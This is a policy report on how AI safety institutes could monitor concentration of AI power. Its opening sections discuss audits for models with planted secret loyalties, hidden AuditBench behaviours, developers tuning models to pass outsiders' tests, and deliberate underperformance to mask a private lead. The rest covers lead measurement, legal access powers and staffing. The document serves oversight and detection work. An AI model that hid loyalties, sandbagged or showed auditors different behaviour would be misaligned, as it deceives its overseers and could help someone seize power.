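Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate conversations from the data in samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most worrying were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three it rated most worrying was. These numbers are small, and the top rating probably missed more than half of the planted conversations in the first case, since a sample of 100 would contain about 12. But finding one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more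 sophisticated attacker might get past this check too.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported more encouraging results in November. The researchers screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that clearly displayed their documented behaviour. Their detection method worked on all seven, but a method with a true success rate of 65% would do the same about 5% of the time. The six models they dropped may also be more similar to a model with a subtle loyalty. The method involves training the model further, which developers have often not let the UK AI Security Institute do.

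It is therefore very useful for auditors to know whom to suspect. If they had 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 situations in which a loyalty might appear, they would have 1,000 combinations to test. At 20 conversations per combination, they would need 20,000 conversations, plus the same number with a trusted model. Cutting the list to five people would reduce the work by nine-tenths. Auditors could shorten the list using power monitoring, which would show who controls the company and which governments depend on it, and internal records, which would show who was able to change the training.

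### When the developer is ahead of the auditor

One objection is that audits are weakest against the developer that matters most, a company far ahead of everyone else. Forethought concedes that such a company might hide a loyalty in its model that outsiders, with weaker AI and less access, could not detect. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that the company could prepare its model for the outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself.

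One reply is that auditors don't have to outwit the model if they can inspect how the company made it. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, the training data, the code and the history of changes to it, because building a loyalty into the model might require unusual steps. It also wants different teams to control different stages of development and several people to review the code. These measures would help a lot while people still do the work, but less if AI systems loyal to the chief executive wrote both the code and the records.

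Davidson also argues that the risk of later discovery should deter people. An executive can't know what tests will exist in five years, and anyone who had kept a copy of the model could then expose the plot. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its parameters, in several places so that people can check the model for tampering. A safety institute would be a sensible place to keep one. However, the risk of discovery is a deterrent only if somebody keeps the model and the new test arrives before the executive has taken power.

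Rival companies could audit each other's models. Davidson suggests armed forces might also use two companies' systems together, with one controlling a robot and the other able to shut it down. This seems the most promising reply, because if one system were loyal to a particular person, that would be little reason to think the other was too. But it needs at least two developers of similar ability.

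Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised another deterrent. A company that can make a model deceive everyone else ought to worry that the model is deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, since the company might have much better tests than outsiders, but he agreed that this worry could make an executive hesitate.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is fairly optimistic about defence, arguing that a secret loyalty has to favour a specific actor and so gives investigators something to look for. That makes hiding a loyalty riskier, but it doesn't make a clean audit conclusive. The value of such an audit depends partly on how far ahead the developer is.

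An audit for secret loyalties would also miss one that is openly declared. A head of state might openly demand that military AI put presidential orders first, and Davidson thinks this could be legal under current American law. The danger would depend on whether courts, legislators or officers could stop the system's deployment.

### Measuring a lead in months

CAISI has already developed a way to measure leads. Its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses a simple form of item response theory, the method that psychologists developed for exams. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, CAISI takes the probability that the model completes the task to be

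p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used a formula in which a model succeeds at a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and obtained a single scale of overall ability. The method works even if some models have not taken every test.

CAISI reports ability in points, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, if a model succeeds on 20% of a set of equally difficult tasks, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 4, so it succeeds on about 71%.

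CAISI measures the American lead in months by finding an American model with a similar score and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cyber capabilities, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

Other measures give very different impressions. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as almost gone, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*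 (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 42% and 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. Once the leading model has an almost perfect score, an easy test can't show how far ahead it is. Estimates of the gap in months depend less on the difficulty of the tests, but they require enough good ones. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, so that estimate is much less certain than the others.

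### Private models and public ones

CAISI's method does not require a model to be public. If a developer let an institute run an unreleased model on the same tasks, the institute could place it on the same scale as public models. Expressing its lead in months would be harder, because no public model would have matched it yet. The institute would have to extrapolate the trend in public models or wait for one to catch up.

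The evaluator METR provides a figure for the rate of progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a private model is L months ahead on this trend, it can handle tasks longer by a factor of

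2^(L / 3.6)

For a six-month lead, that is 2^1.67, or about 3.2.

| Private lead | Length of task compared with the best public model |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

METR estimates that the best public models can handle new tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. A company with a private lead of six months would have a model that could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long, or 86 hours, which is roughly two working weeks. A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled only every eight months, as UK AISI once estimated for cyber tasks, a six-month lead would mean tasks only 1.7 times as long.

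The calculation assumes that private models follow the public trend, which they might not if a company's best model speeds up the company's research. It also covers only the kind of task METR uses. A company could be six months ahead in programming but level with its rivals in political persuasion, which might matter more to somebody seeking power. Even within cyber tests, CAISI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits (57% to 41%) but not at finding hidden flags.

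An institute would have to run these tests when a company begins using a model internally, because a test shortly before release would come too late to show most of a private lead. The institute would also have to check for deliberate underperformance, because a developer or a secretly loyal model might use it to make the lead look smaller.

Two versions of the same model can also differ in their safeguards. CAISI measured the abilities of the leading American models with some safeguards off, while the public gets versions with those safeguards on. Employees may have access to a version that refuses very little. A monitor could test the public and employee versions on the same dangerous tasks and report the difference.

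But the same lead could be harmless or alarming depending on who can use it. Forethought considers a private lead much more dangerous if only a few executives or officials have access than if thousands of employees, outside auditors and members of the legislature do. A group that can run a million copies of a model also has a large advantage over one that can run only a hundred copies of the same model, but a benchmark score would be the same for both. An institute would need access logs and compute records to know whether the lead gave anyone power.

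### Unlawful and partisan orders

Forethought proposes that AI systems should follow the law, and that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Evaluators could test both rules by writing requests that an official might plausibly make, some lawful and some not, and recording which ones the model carries out. The test needs lawful requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

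A test for partisanship could use pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits. For example, an official could ask for reasons to investigate charities that support the government in one request, and charities that support the opposition in the other. Suppose a model complied with 10 of 100 requests aimed at the government's supporters and 30 of 100 aimed at its opponents. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if the requests are independent, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators could also vary the rank of the person giving the order to see whether the model would break the law for a president but not for a clerk.

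Deciding which answers are correct is hard, because a constitutional crisis often arises when two authorities disagree about what is legal. Forethought considers having the model follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, defer to a committee or court, or judge for itself. But following the rule-writers' intentions would give them too much power, the committee could stage its own coup, and the model's judgement might be poor. Evaluators can still test the clear cases. In unclear cases, they could report what the model does and let lawmakers decide whether they want that behaviour.

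Perfect obedience to the law might not be desirable either. Filan's example is the founding of the United States, which involved breaking British law. AI systems that enforced every existing law could make a bad government impossible to remove. Davidson accepts the problem and suggests that models might need to weigh broader interests in a crisis. That would make their behaviour much harder to score and give whoever trained them more influence over the outcome.

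Tests of single requests would also miss some of the worst misuse. Forethought notes that a plan to seize power may consist largely of legal activities such as lobbying, and that the pattern may show only over many sessions. Somebody would have to review records of real use to find it.

### Political slant

CAISI, the American centre, has more experience with political slant. It asked five models politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and calculated how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers supported. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers supported about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing it only in English would have missed most of the slant.

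The same method could measure a slant towards an American party, company or president, but evaluators would need a different list of talking points. CAISI included OpenAI's GPT-5 in the comparison, so it could test American models, but its mandate for this work covers only foreign influence. A government body would also find it politically awkward to decide what counts as a domestic party's talking points, and might do better to let outside experts from several parties write and score the questions.

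*AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That is probably right for a bias that affects many answers, but less convincing for a narrow one. Some AuditBench models are sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found this bias in one such model in just 1 of 16 investigations using ordinary conversation, and in up to 15 of 16 with better tools. Another hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. A government model could similarly give ministers and auditors different answers, so evaluators would have to vary who appears to be asking.

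They would also have to test the version that the government uses. A ministry may give a model its own standing instructions, connect it to private documents or ask the supplier to make it refuse less often. CAISI warns that Z.ai's online version of GLM-5.2 might give different results from the copy CAISI tested, especially on safeguards. A test of the public version would therefore be weak evidence about a version on a classified network. Even a test of the right version would go out of date if somebody changed its instructions.

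A model's refusal also gives less protection than an official's. A government that gets a refusal can try a different model, ask the supplier to remove the refusals, or drop the supplier, as the American administration did with Anthropic. A refusal might stop the plan if it automatically alerted a court or a legislative committee, but if only the person who gave the order saw it, that person could try again. The model's refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

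## Legal powers to obtain the data

An evaluator who wants to know whether a ministry's AI favours the minister needs the version of the model that the ministry runs. Finding out what the ministry does with it, or whether the supplier could switch it off, requires records that a company or the government may refuse to hand over. A monitor of AI power could need three different legal powers:

- Model access is the right to run a model, perhaps before its release and with its safeguards off. It would help evaluators look for secret loyalties and measure private leads.
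- Company information covers contracts, sales, customer lists and internal documents. It would show how many of Google's chips DeepMind uses, or on what terms SpaceX can take chips back from Anthropic.
- Government information covers what public bodies buy and do. It would show how many people American agents have scanned with Mobile Fortify, and who could order them to stop.

Power monitoring depends mostly on company and government information, because testing a model doesn't reveal who owns the chips, who holds the contracts or how the market is divided. But the debate about the institutes' powers is nearly all about access to models. An institute could gain the right to test every model in the country without being able to require developers to disclose their customer lists.

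### Testing by agreement

UK AISI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, calls the institute's work invaluable but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, made a similar criticism in July and called for a regulator that could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

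Cooperation can also let the developer influence what the public reads. In November, the committee's chair told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The British government has not committed to a law. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the November session, Burnham set out four principles, including transparency from developers about risks and incidents, and checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies. An expert inside a company could learn a lot about who uses its best models, but the principle covers only how well the developer manages risks.

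CAISSI also relies on agreements. The safety pact that President Trump announced in September is voluntary (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

In practice, the companies may have little choice. In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that the whole industry must report incidents immediately (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a proposed law requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

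Political pressure can get results, but it is a poor substitute for a legal power to gather information. A statute defines what officials may ask for, gives the company a way to object and stays in force when the White House changes its mind. White House pressure also can't help officials investigate the White House itself. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026, carried by PBS News). That may help the centre obtain information from companies, but it further reduces the centre's independence.

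### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Commons committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The table lists what we might learn about the concentration of AI power if these gaps were closed.

| Gap | What closing it might reveal about power |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nothing directly, though Parliament could count concentrated power as a harm |
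| Statutory powers for model access | Secret loyalties, political slant and private leads |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Whether a developer restricts its strongest models as it claims to |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Which models a company uses privately, and perhaps who uses them |
| Safety evidence before release | Mostly properties of the model |
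| Mandatory incident reporting | An undisclosed deployment, once something has gone wrong |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing, unless officials have to explain how they use it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Who is about to publish a powerful open-weight model |
| Liability and redress | Company documents that come out in court |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Almost anything that an employee knows and is willing to report |

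None of the ten covers compute ownership, market share or the state's use of AI. Controls on internal deployment come closest to routine monitoring, because a regulator enforcing them would need to know which systems companies run before release. Whistleblowers could reveal more, but their disclosures are too unpredictable to support a yearly series of figures.

Closing two of the gaps carelessly could increase concentration. A power to halt deployment would strengthen ministers, and strict rules on open-weight releases would favour a few companies.

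Even a strong British law would have limited reach. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. Britain could make model access a condition of selling to British customers, but it would find it much harder to obtain a copy of the lease for a data centre in Texas.

Another parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is more relevant to government information. It examines the obligations of public bodies and lists lack of transparency among the problems with AI systems in use. The committee can require documents and examine witnesses, but the House of Commons has not fined anybody since 1666, so its committees rely heavily on embarrassing those who refuse.

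### The American bills

In June 2026 a House panel advanced a bill to establish the American centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre would still test models by voluntary agreement and would have no regulatory or enforcement authority.

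The bill would require a yearly report on international competition in AI, including a comparison of American systems with those of adversaries. It would also require the centre to measure "economic security risks", a phrase broad enough to cover dependence on one supplier. But to study that dependence, the centre would have to rely on information that companies volunteered.

The House bill's confidentiality rules would make this harder. The centre could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer gave the centre a contract requiring the developer to buy all its computing from one cloud company, the centre might be able to show the contract to a competition authority, but lawyers would then argue over whether the authority could act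 on it. The bill would, however, allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre needs more authority and to advise Congress.

A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has similar limits. The centre would assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, and would gain no new enforcement authority. Only the centre and the company could see material the company called confidential, though the centre could share anonymised, aggregated figures.

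Under that exception, the centre could probably publish an HHI for compute, which names no company, if enough owners volunteered their figures. But readers could not check whom the centre had counted as an owner, a choice that made a fourfold difference in the earlier example of five owners. An owner that wanted to look small could also decline to take part.

The Senate bill would also have the centre examine weaknesses in the supply of AI hardware and help federal agencies evaluate their own AI. These tasks are close to monitoring the concentration of AI power, but the bill gives the centre no right to demand records for either.

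Hashim and colleagues describe three stronger proposals before Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. These bills would replace voluntary testing with something much closer to a right of access. MONITOR would also require a licence for each advanced model. Banking regulators ask who owns and controls an applicant before they license a bank, and Congress could require the same information from applicants for an AI licence. This may be the easiest way to collect company information under a law about model safety.

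### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

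The purpose of the Act limits these powers. The required documentation covers how much computation went into training a model, but not who owned the machines or could take them back. The Commission has a better reason to ask about customers, because it can classify a model as a systemic risk partly on the basis of the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A monitor could use counts of these users to measure adoption.

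The Act also requires public authorities to register many of the high-risk AI systems they use. This could eventually give Europe better information about governments' use of AI than Britain or the United States has. But the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, and the public won't be able to see the entries for policing, migration and border control.

The Commission must keep the information it collects confidential. It can share it with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable arrangement, but UK AISI isn't a regulator, so Britain might have to give the institute a legal role before it could receive the information.

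### Competition and consumer authorities

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions about their organisation, conduct, management and relations with other businesses, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used these orders for its staff report on cloud partnerships, so it has already obtained the kind of contract that someone measuring the concentration of AI power would want to see.

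The fine for ignoring a section 6(b) order is only about $700 a day, or roughly a quarter of a million dollars a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. A court order is a stronger deterrent because defying one is contempt. The FTC can put the same questions to up to nine companies without clearance from the White House's OMB. That is enough to cover the largest cloud companies and developers, but a full survey of data-centre owners would need clearance.

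In October the FTC used a different power when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, through which it gathers evidence for a possible lawsuit. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to Curi, each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency plans to make executives testify. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers the evaluator METR.

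The FTC can compel AI companies to produce a great deal of information, but the reported demands concern harm to consumers, not who controls the companies' chips or which agencies buy their models. The FTC's chair also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which could discourage the agency from asking awkward questions about government customers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand documents and information from any business when it investigates a market or a suspected breach of competition law. If a business refuses, the CMA can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

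The CMA can also require a large digital company with strategic market status, such as Google in search, to carry out a specific demonstration or test. Officials could use this power to see how a product treats rival AI services. This would give them limited model access as well as company information. UK AISI staff could help design the test.

Neither the FTC nor the CMA can freely share its files with an evaluation institute. The FTC may give confidential business information to law enforcement agencies, but CAISI is not one. British officials commit a crime if they disclose information the CMA has collected about a business, unless they have a legal ground for doing so. One ground is that the disclosure helps the CMA do its own job. The CMA could therefore probably show documents to evaluators advising it on a case, but probably could not send those documents to an institute building an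 index of concentration.

### Export controls and statistics

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department. An exporter that needs a licence for AI chips has to state the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. The bureau can demand and inspect records, and deliberately violating the controls can lead to 20 years in prison. The law keeps licensing information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. An agreement within the department might therefore be enough for CAISI to see some of this information.

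Data from export controls would help track Chinese purchases and smuggling, but it would be of very little use for measuring the balance between Google, Microsoft and Amazon, because an American company needs no export licence to install American chips in the United States.

The United States once planned to collect domestic data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of every cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so by that measure the threshold was about 50,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 1, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, would have been far above it.

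President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rules for regular reporting. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A future president might revive the reports under the same act, without new legislation, if Congress keeps it in force. But a later president could easily cancel that order too, so a dedicated law would better protect data collection over many years.

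Statistics agencies have the broadest powers to require answers from businesses and some of the strictest limits on what they may reveal. The US Census Bureau can require companies to answer its economic census, and Britain's Office for National Statistics can require them to answer its business surveys. The fines for not answering are small, up to £2,500 in Britain, but most companies comply. Both agencies may use the answers only for statistics and research, and must not publish figures that reveal an individual company's data.

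This rule causes the most trouble in concentrated markets, the ones a power monitor cares about. Suppose three companies own 60, 35 and 5 units of compute, and the agency publishes the total of 100. The second company can subtract its own 35 and conclude that the largest has at most 65, about 8% above the true figure. A statistics agency would normally withhold the total to prevent this. An institute might send approved researchers to work on the data in a secure facility, but they could take out only results that protected each company's secrets.

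The British office can also ask other government departments for the information it needs for statistics. If a department refuses, the office can put the request and the reply before Parliament. An institute with the same right could ask every ministry for a list of its AI systems, and a refusal would at least become public.

### Auditors and data protection

Auditors have the clearest existing right to government information. Congress's auditor, the GAO, can demand records from federal agencies and go to court if they refuse. Under many government contracts, it can also examine the contractor's records that relate directly to the contract, which would be useful when a company such as Palantir supplies another company's model. Its British counterpart, the National Audit Office, has a right to see the documents it reasonably needs from departments and can require officials to explain them.

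Neither body can fine a department. Their power comes from reporting to a legislature, where officials are reluctant to explain a refusal. The National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it could ask whether a ministry knew how accurate its surveillance system was, but not whether the ministry should watch people at all. Auditors also have to protect confidential records, so an institute would find it easier to lend them specialists for an audit than to obtain copies of the evidence.

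For surveillance inside Britain, the ICO can inspect how a police force or company uses personal data and can fine a public body up to £17.5 million. It needs a legal ground to disclose what it finds, much as the CMA does. No British or American body can compel the police in Belgrade or Kampala to answer. Export licences may show some sales to those forces, but the products covered vary and many facial recognition systems need no licence.

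### What state laws make developers report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers must normally report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

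The most relevant provision for monitoring power is California's requirement that large developers send regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal that a company has a powerful private model, but because the company writes them, they may not show how far ahead the model is or who can use it. New York requires large developers to register, which could help establish who owns them. Neither law provides a count of chips, a list of government customers or a market share.

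### What a sharing agreement can do

A sharing agreement works well when the body that owns the information is free to share it. CAISI's 2026 agreement with GSA, the federal purchasing agency, could in principle expand to include figures on which agencies use which models. But an agreement can't override a statute, and most information obtained by legal compulsion is covered by a statute that limits its use. Where that statute is too narrow, a legislature would have to name the institute as a permitted recipient and say what it may do with the data.

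Defence and intelligence secrecy limits all of these arrangements. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US president can block GAO from suing to obtain certain intelligence records. Staff with security clearance might learn about a secret deployment and still be unable to publish what they learned. An institute may only be able to report confidentially to a legislative committee.

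| Data | Power needed | Who holds it now | How an institute could get the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Company information, especially contracts and figures on use | The FTC and the CMA for particular inquiries; the US export-control bureau for licensed exports | Agreement within the Commerce Department for some export data; new law for a full register of owners, tenants and contract terms |
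| Government deployments | Government information, plus contractors' records | OMB, GAO and the National Audit Office | Agreement for ordinary uses if agencies consent; new law to overcome a refusal; confidential reporting at best for secret uses |
| AI surveillance | Government information at home; nobody can compel most foreign buyers | The ICO for personal data in Britain; export-control agencies for some sales abroad | Joint work with the ICO; agreement or new law for export data; public sources for most other countries |
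| Market shares and adoption | Company information on sales, customers and switching | The FTC, the CMA and, for users of general-purpose models, the European Commission; statistics agencies for business surveys | Joint work with a competition authority; approved research on statistical data; new law for regular figures on named companies |

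## Staff, budget and the risk to existing access

A legal right to see contracts and accounts would be of little use to an institute whose staff couldn't interpret them. UK AISI and CAISI mostly hired people to test models. Monitoring the concentration of AI power would also require people from other professions, so an institute would need more money or have to do less testing.

### Who works at the institutes

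UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. Narayan (2026) gave a similar figure in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The technical staff come from AI companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and work with policy and operations staff, some of whom have worked in the prime minister's office or in national security. These descriptions don't mention competition economists or forensic accountants, though some staff may have done such work before.

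The AI Security Institute has advertised for a deputy director of talent and operations, whose duties include finance and procurement. These duties involve keeping the institute within its budget and buying its computing power, not investigating other organisations' accounts. In 2026 the institute also advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay their senior researchers.

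In 2024, the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for special arrangements to help it compete for specialists. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the specialists the institute wanted as among "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". Many of the resulting appointments are short. The institute appointed its head of testing for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025), and the 2024 *Response* from DSIT, its parent department, mentions short-term appointments of people with skills the civil service lacked.

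Short appointments suit a field that changes every few months, but they are a problem for a monitor that must measure the same thing the same way for ten years. If the person who decided how to count joint ventures leaves after two years, their successor may count them differently and report a change that never happened.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff of CAISI, the American centre, and almost six times its funding. It also reports that CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

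### What the institutes can spend

Several very different figures for the American centre's budget are in circulation, because they describe different things:

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
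| $20 million a year | The amount in the House bill to establish the centre in law |
| $26 million a year | An outside estimate for a centre that does only its most important tasks |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million a year | An outside estimate for a centre that does everything the administration's AI plan asks of it |
| About $100 million a year | What the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need |

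Both $10 million and $15 million are correct for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The loan covered only two years, so the centre can't count on the higher figure continuing.

The $20 million reflects a political limit more than an estimate of need. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte proposed $100 million in an amendment but withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

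The two outside estimates come from IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP multiplies a technical salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per post. Its larger budget includes $52 million for the main programmes and the remaining $32 million for leadership, support staff, contractors, computing power and other overheads.

On IFP's assumptions, $15 million would pay for about 33 people after allowing for contractors and computing power. The centre could have more staff if its average salary is lower than IFP assumes or if other agencies pay some of them.

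None of IFP's programmes would measure the concentration of power within the United States. Its $13.7 million for running evaluations and watching the AI landscape includes research on foreign adoption and international competition, and even the $26 million centre could do some of that research. But a register of who controls American compute would be an additional task, and it would need funding beyond the increase to $84 million.

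UK AISI's budget is probably a little under $90 million a year (six times CAISI's $15 million), or roughly £65 million to £70 million. It is due to receive another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, or £24 million a year over five. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards.

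### The missing professions

A monitor would need competition economists to assess market power and lawyers to interpret contracts. The lawyers would also have to decide what the monitor may publish, because a company would probably object to a finding that it could shut down a rival.

Forensic accountants trace where money came from and what it was for. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which then spends $800 million of it on the chip maker's chips. The sale may look like ordinary demand. An accountant would connect the two transactions and ask whether the investment also gave the chip maker a say in how the cloud company uses the chips.

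Survey statisticians have to deal with people who don't reply, a problem that model evaluators rarely face. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies depend on a single AI supplier, and a monitor surveys all 1,000. If 20% of the dependent companies reply and 40% of the others do, the monitor gets 80 replies from dependent companies and 240 from the rest. It would conclude that 25% are dependent, when the true figure is 40%. Surveying 10,000 companies at the same response rates would produce the same error with a narrower margin of error around the estimate.

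Procurement analysts know how public bodies record their purchases. An agency may agree general terms with a supplier in one contract and order an AI system years later, so the original contract may not mention AI. Open-source investigators search public material such as planning applications, company registers, satellite images and archived web pages, and check whether independent sources agree. UK AISI's cyber specialists probably have some of this skill, since many security investigations involve working out who runs a computer system.

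Country specialists may be the hardest staff for a security body to employ. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow and restrictive British security clearance can keep out experts who haven't lived in the UK for long. Someone who grew up in China or Serbia might be very good at reading contracts from that country but unable to join the institute's discussions of them.

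Britain's competition authority, the CMA, already had economists and lawyers when it created a data unit, whose data scientists, engineers and digital forensics specialists support its investigations. A safety institute would have to add economists and lawyers to a technical staff, which seems harder. A lone competition economist among machine-learning researchers would have nobody to check their work and no case files to learn from.

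Epoch AI is an encouraging example because it studies chip ownership, among many other subjects, with only a few dozen staff. But it works largely from public evidence. A government monitor with legal powers would also need people to request confidential records, deal with objections and keep the records secure.

V-Dem, the democracy project, has a fairly small central staff and relies on thousands of outside experts who each do a limited amount of rating. A power monitor could do the same for surveillance. Paying five experts in each of 50 countries $500 each per year would cost $125,000 annually, about a third of IFP's cost for one full-time post. The experts would work from public sources, so most wouldn't need clearance.

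### A team of twelve

The table describes a small team that could track compute, government deployments, surveillance and markets. The last column shows whether an institute's current staff could do each job.

| Role | Posts | Main work | Present staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement statistician | 1 | Design indicators and estimate uncertainty | At once |
| Data engineer | 1 | Combine records and keep every past version | At once |
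| Compute analyst | 1 | Convert chips and electrical power into usable compute | At once |
| Model evaluator | 1 | Run switching tests and audits for hidden loyalties | At once |
| Survey statistician | 1 | Choose samples and correct for missing replies | After training |
| Procurement analyst | 1 | Find AI in contracts, orders and amendments | After training |
| Open-source investigator | 1 | Check claims against public records and images | After training |
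| Competition economist | 2 | Define markets and assess market power | No |
| Forensic accountant | 1 | Trace ownership, loans and payments | No |
| Lawyer | 1 | Interpret rights of control and clear publications | No |
| Country specialist | 1 | Run the network of outside experts | No |

Present staff could fill four of the twelve posts immediately and three more after training, which might include six months at a purchasing agency or a statistics office. The institute would have to recruit or borrow people for the other five. The training estimates are optimistic for anyone expected to work alone. A statistician can learn the theory of missing replies in a few weeks, but learning which companies tend to ignore surveys takes experience.

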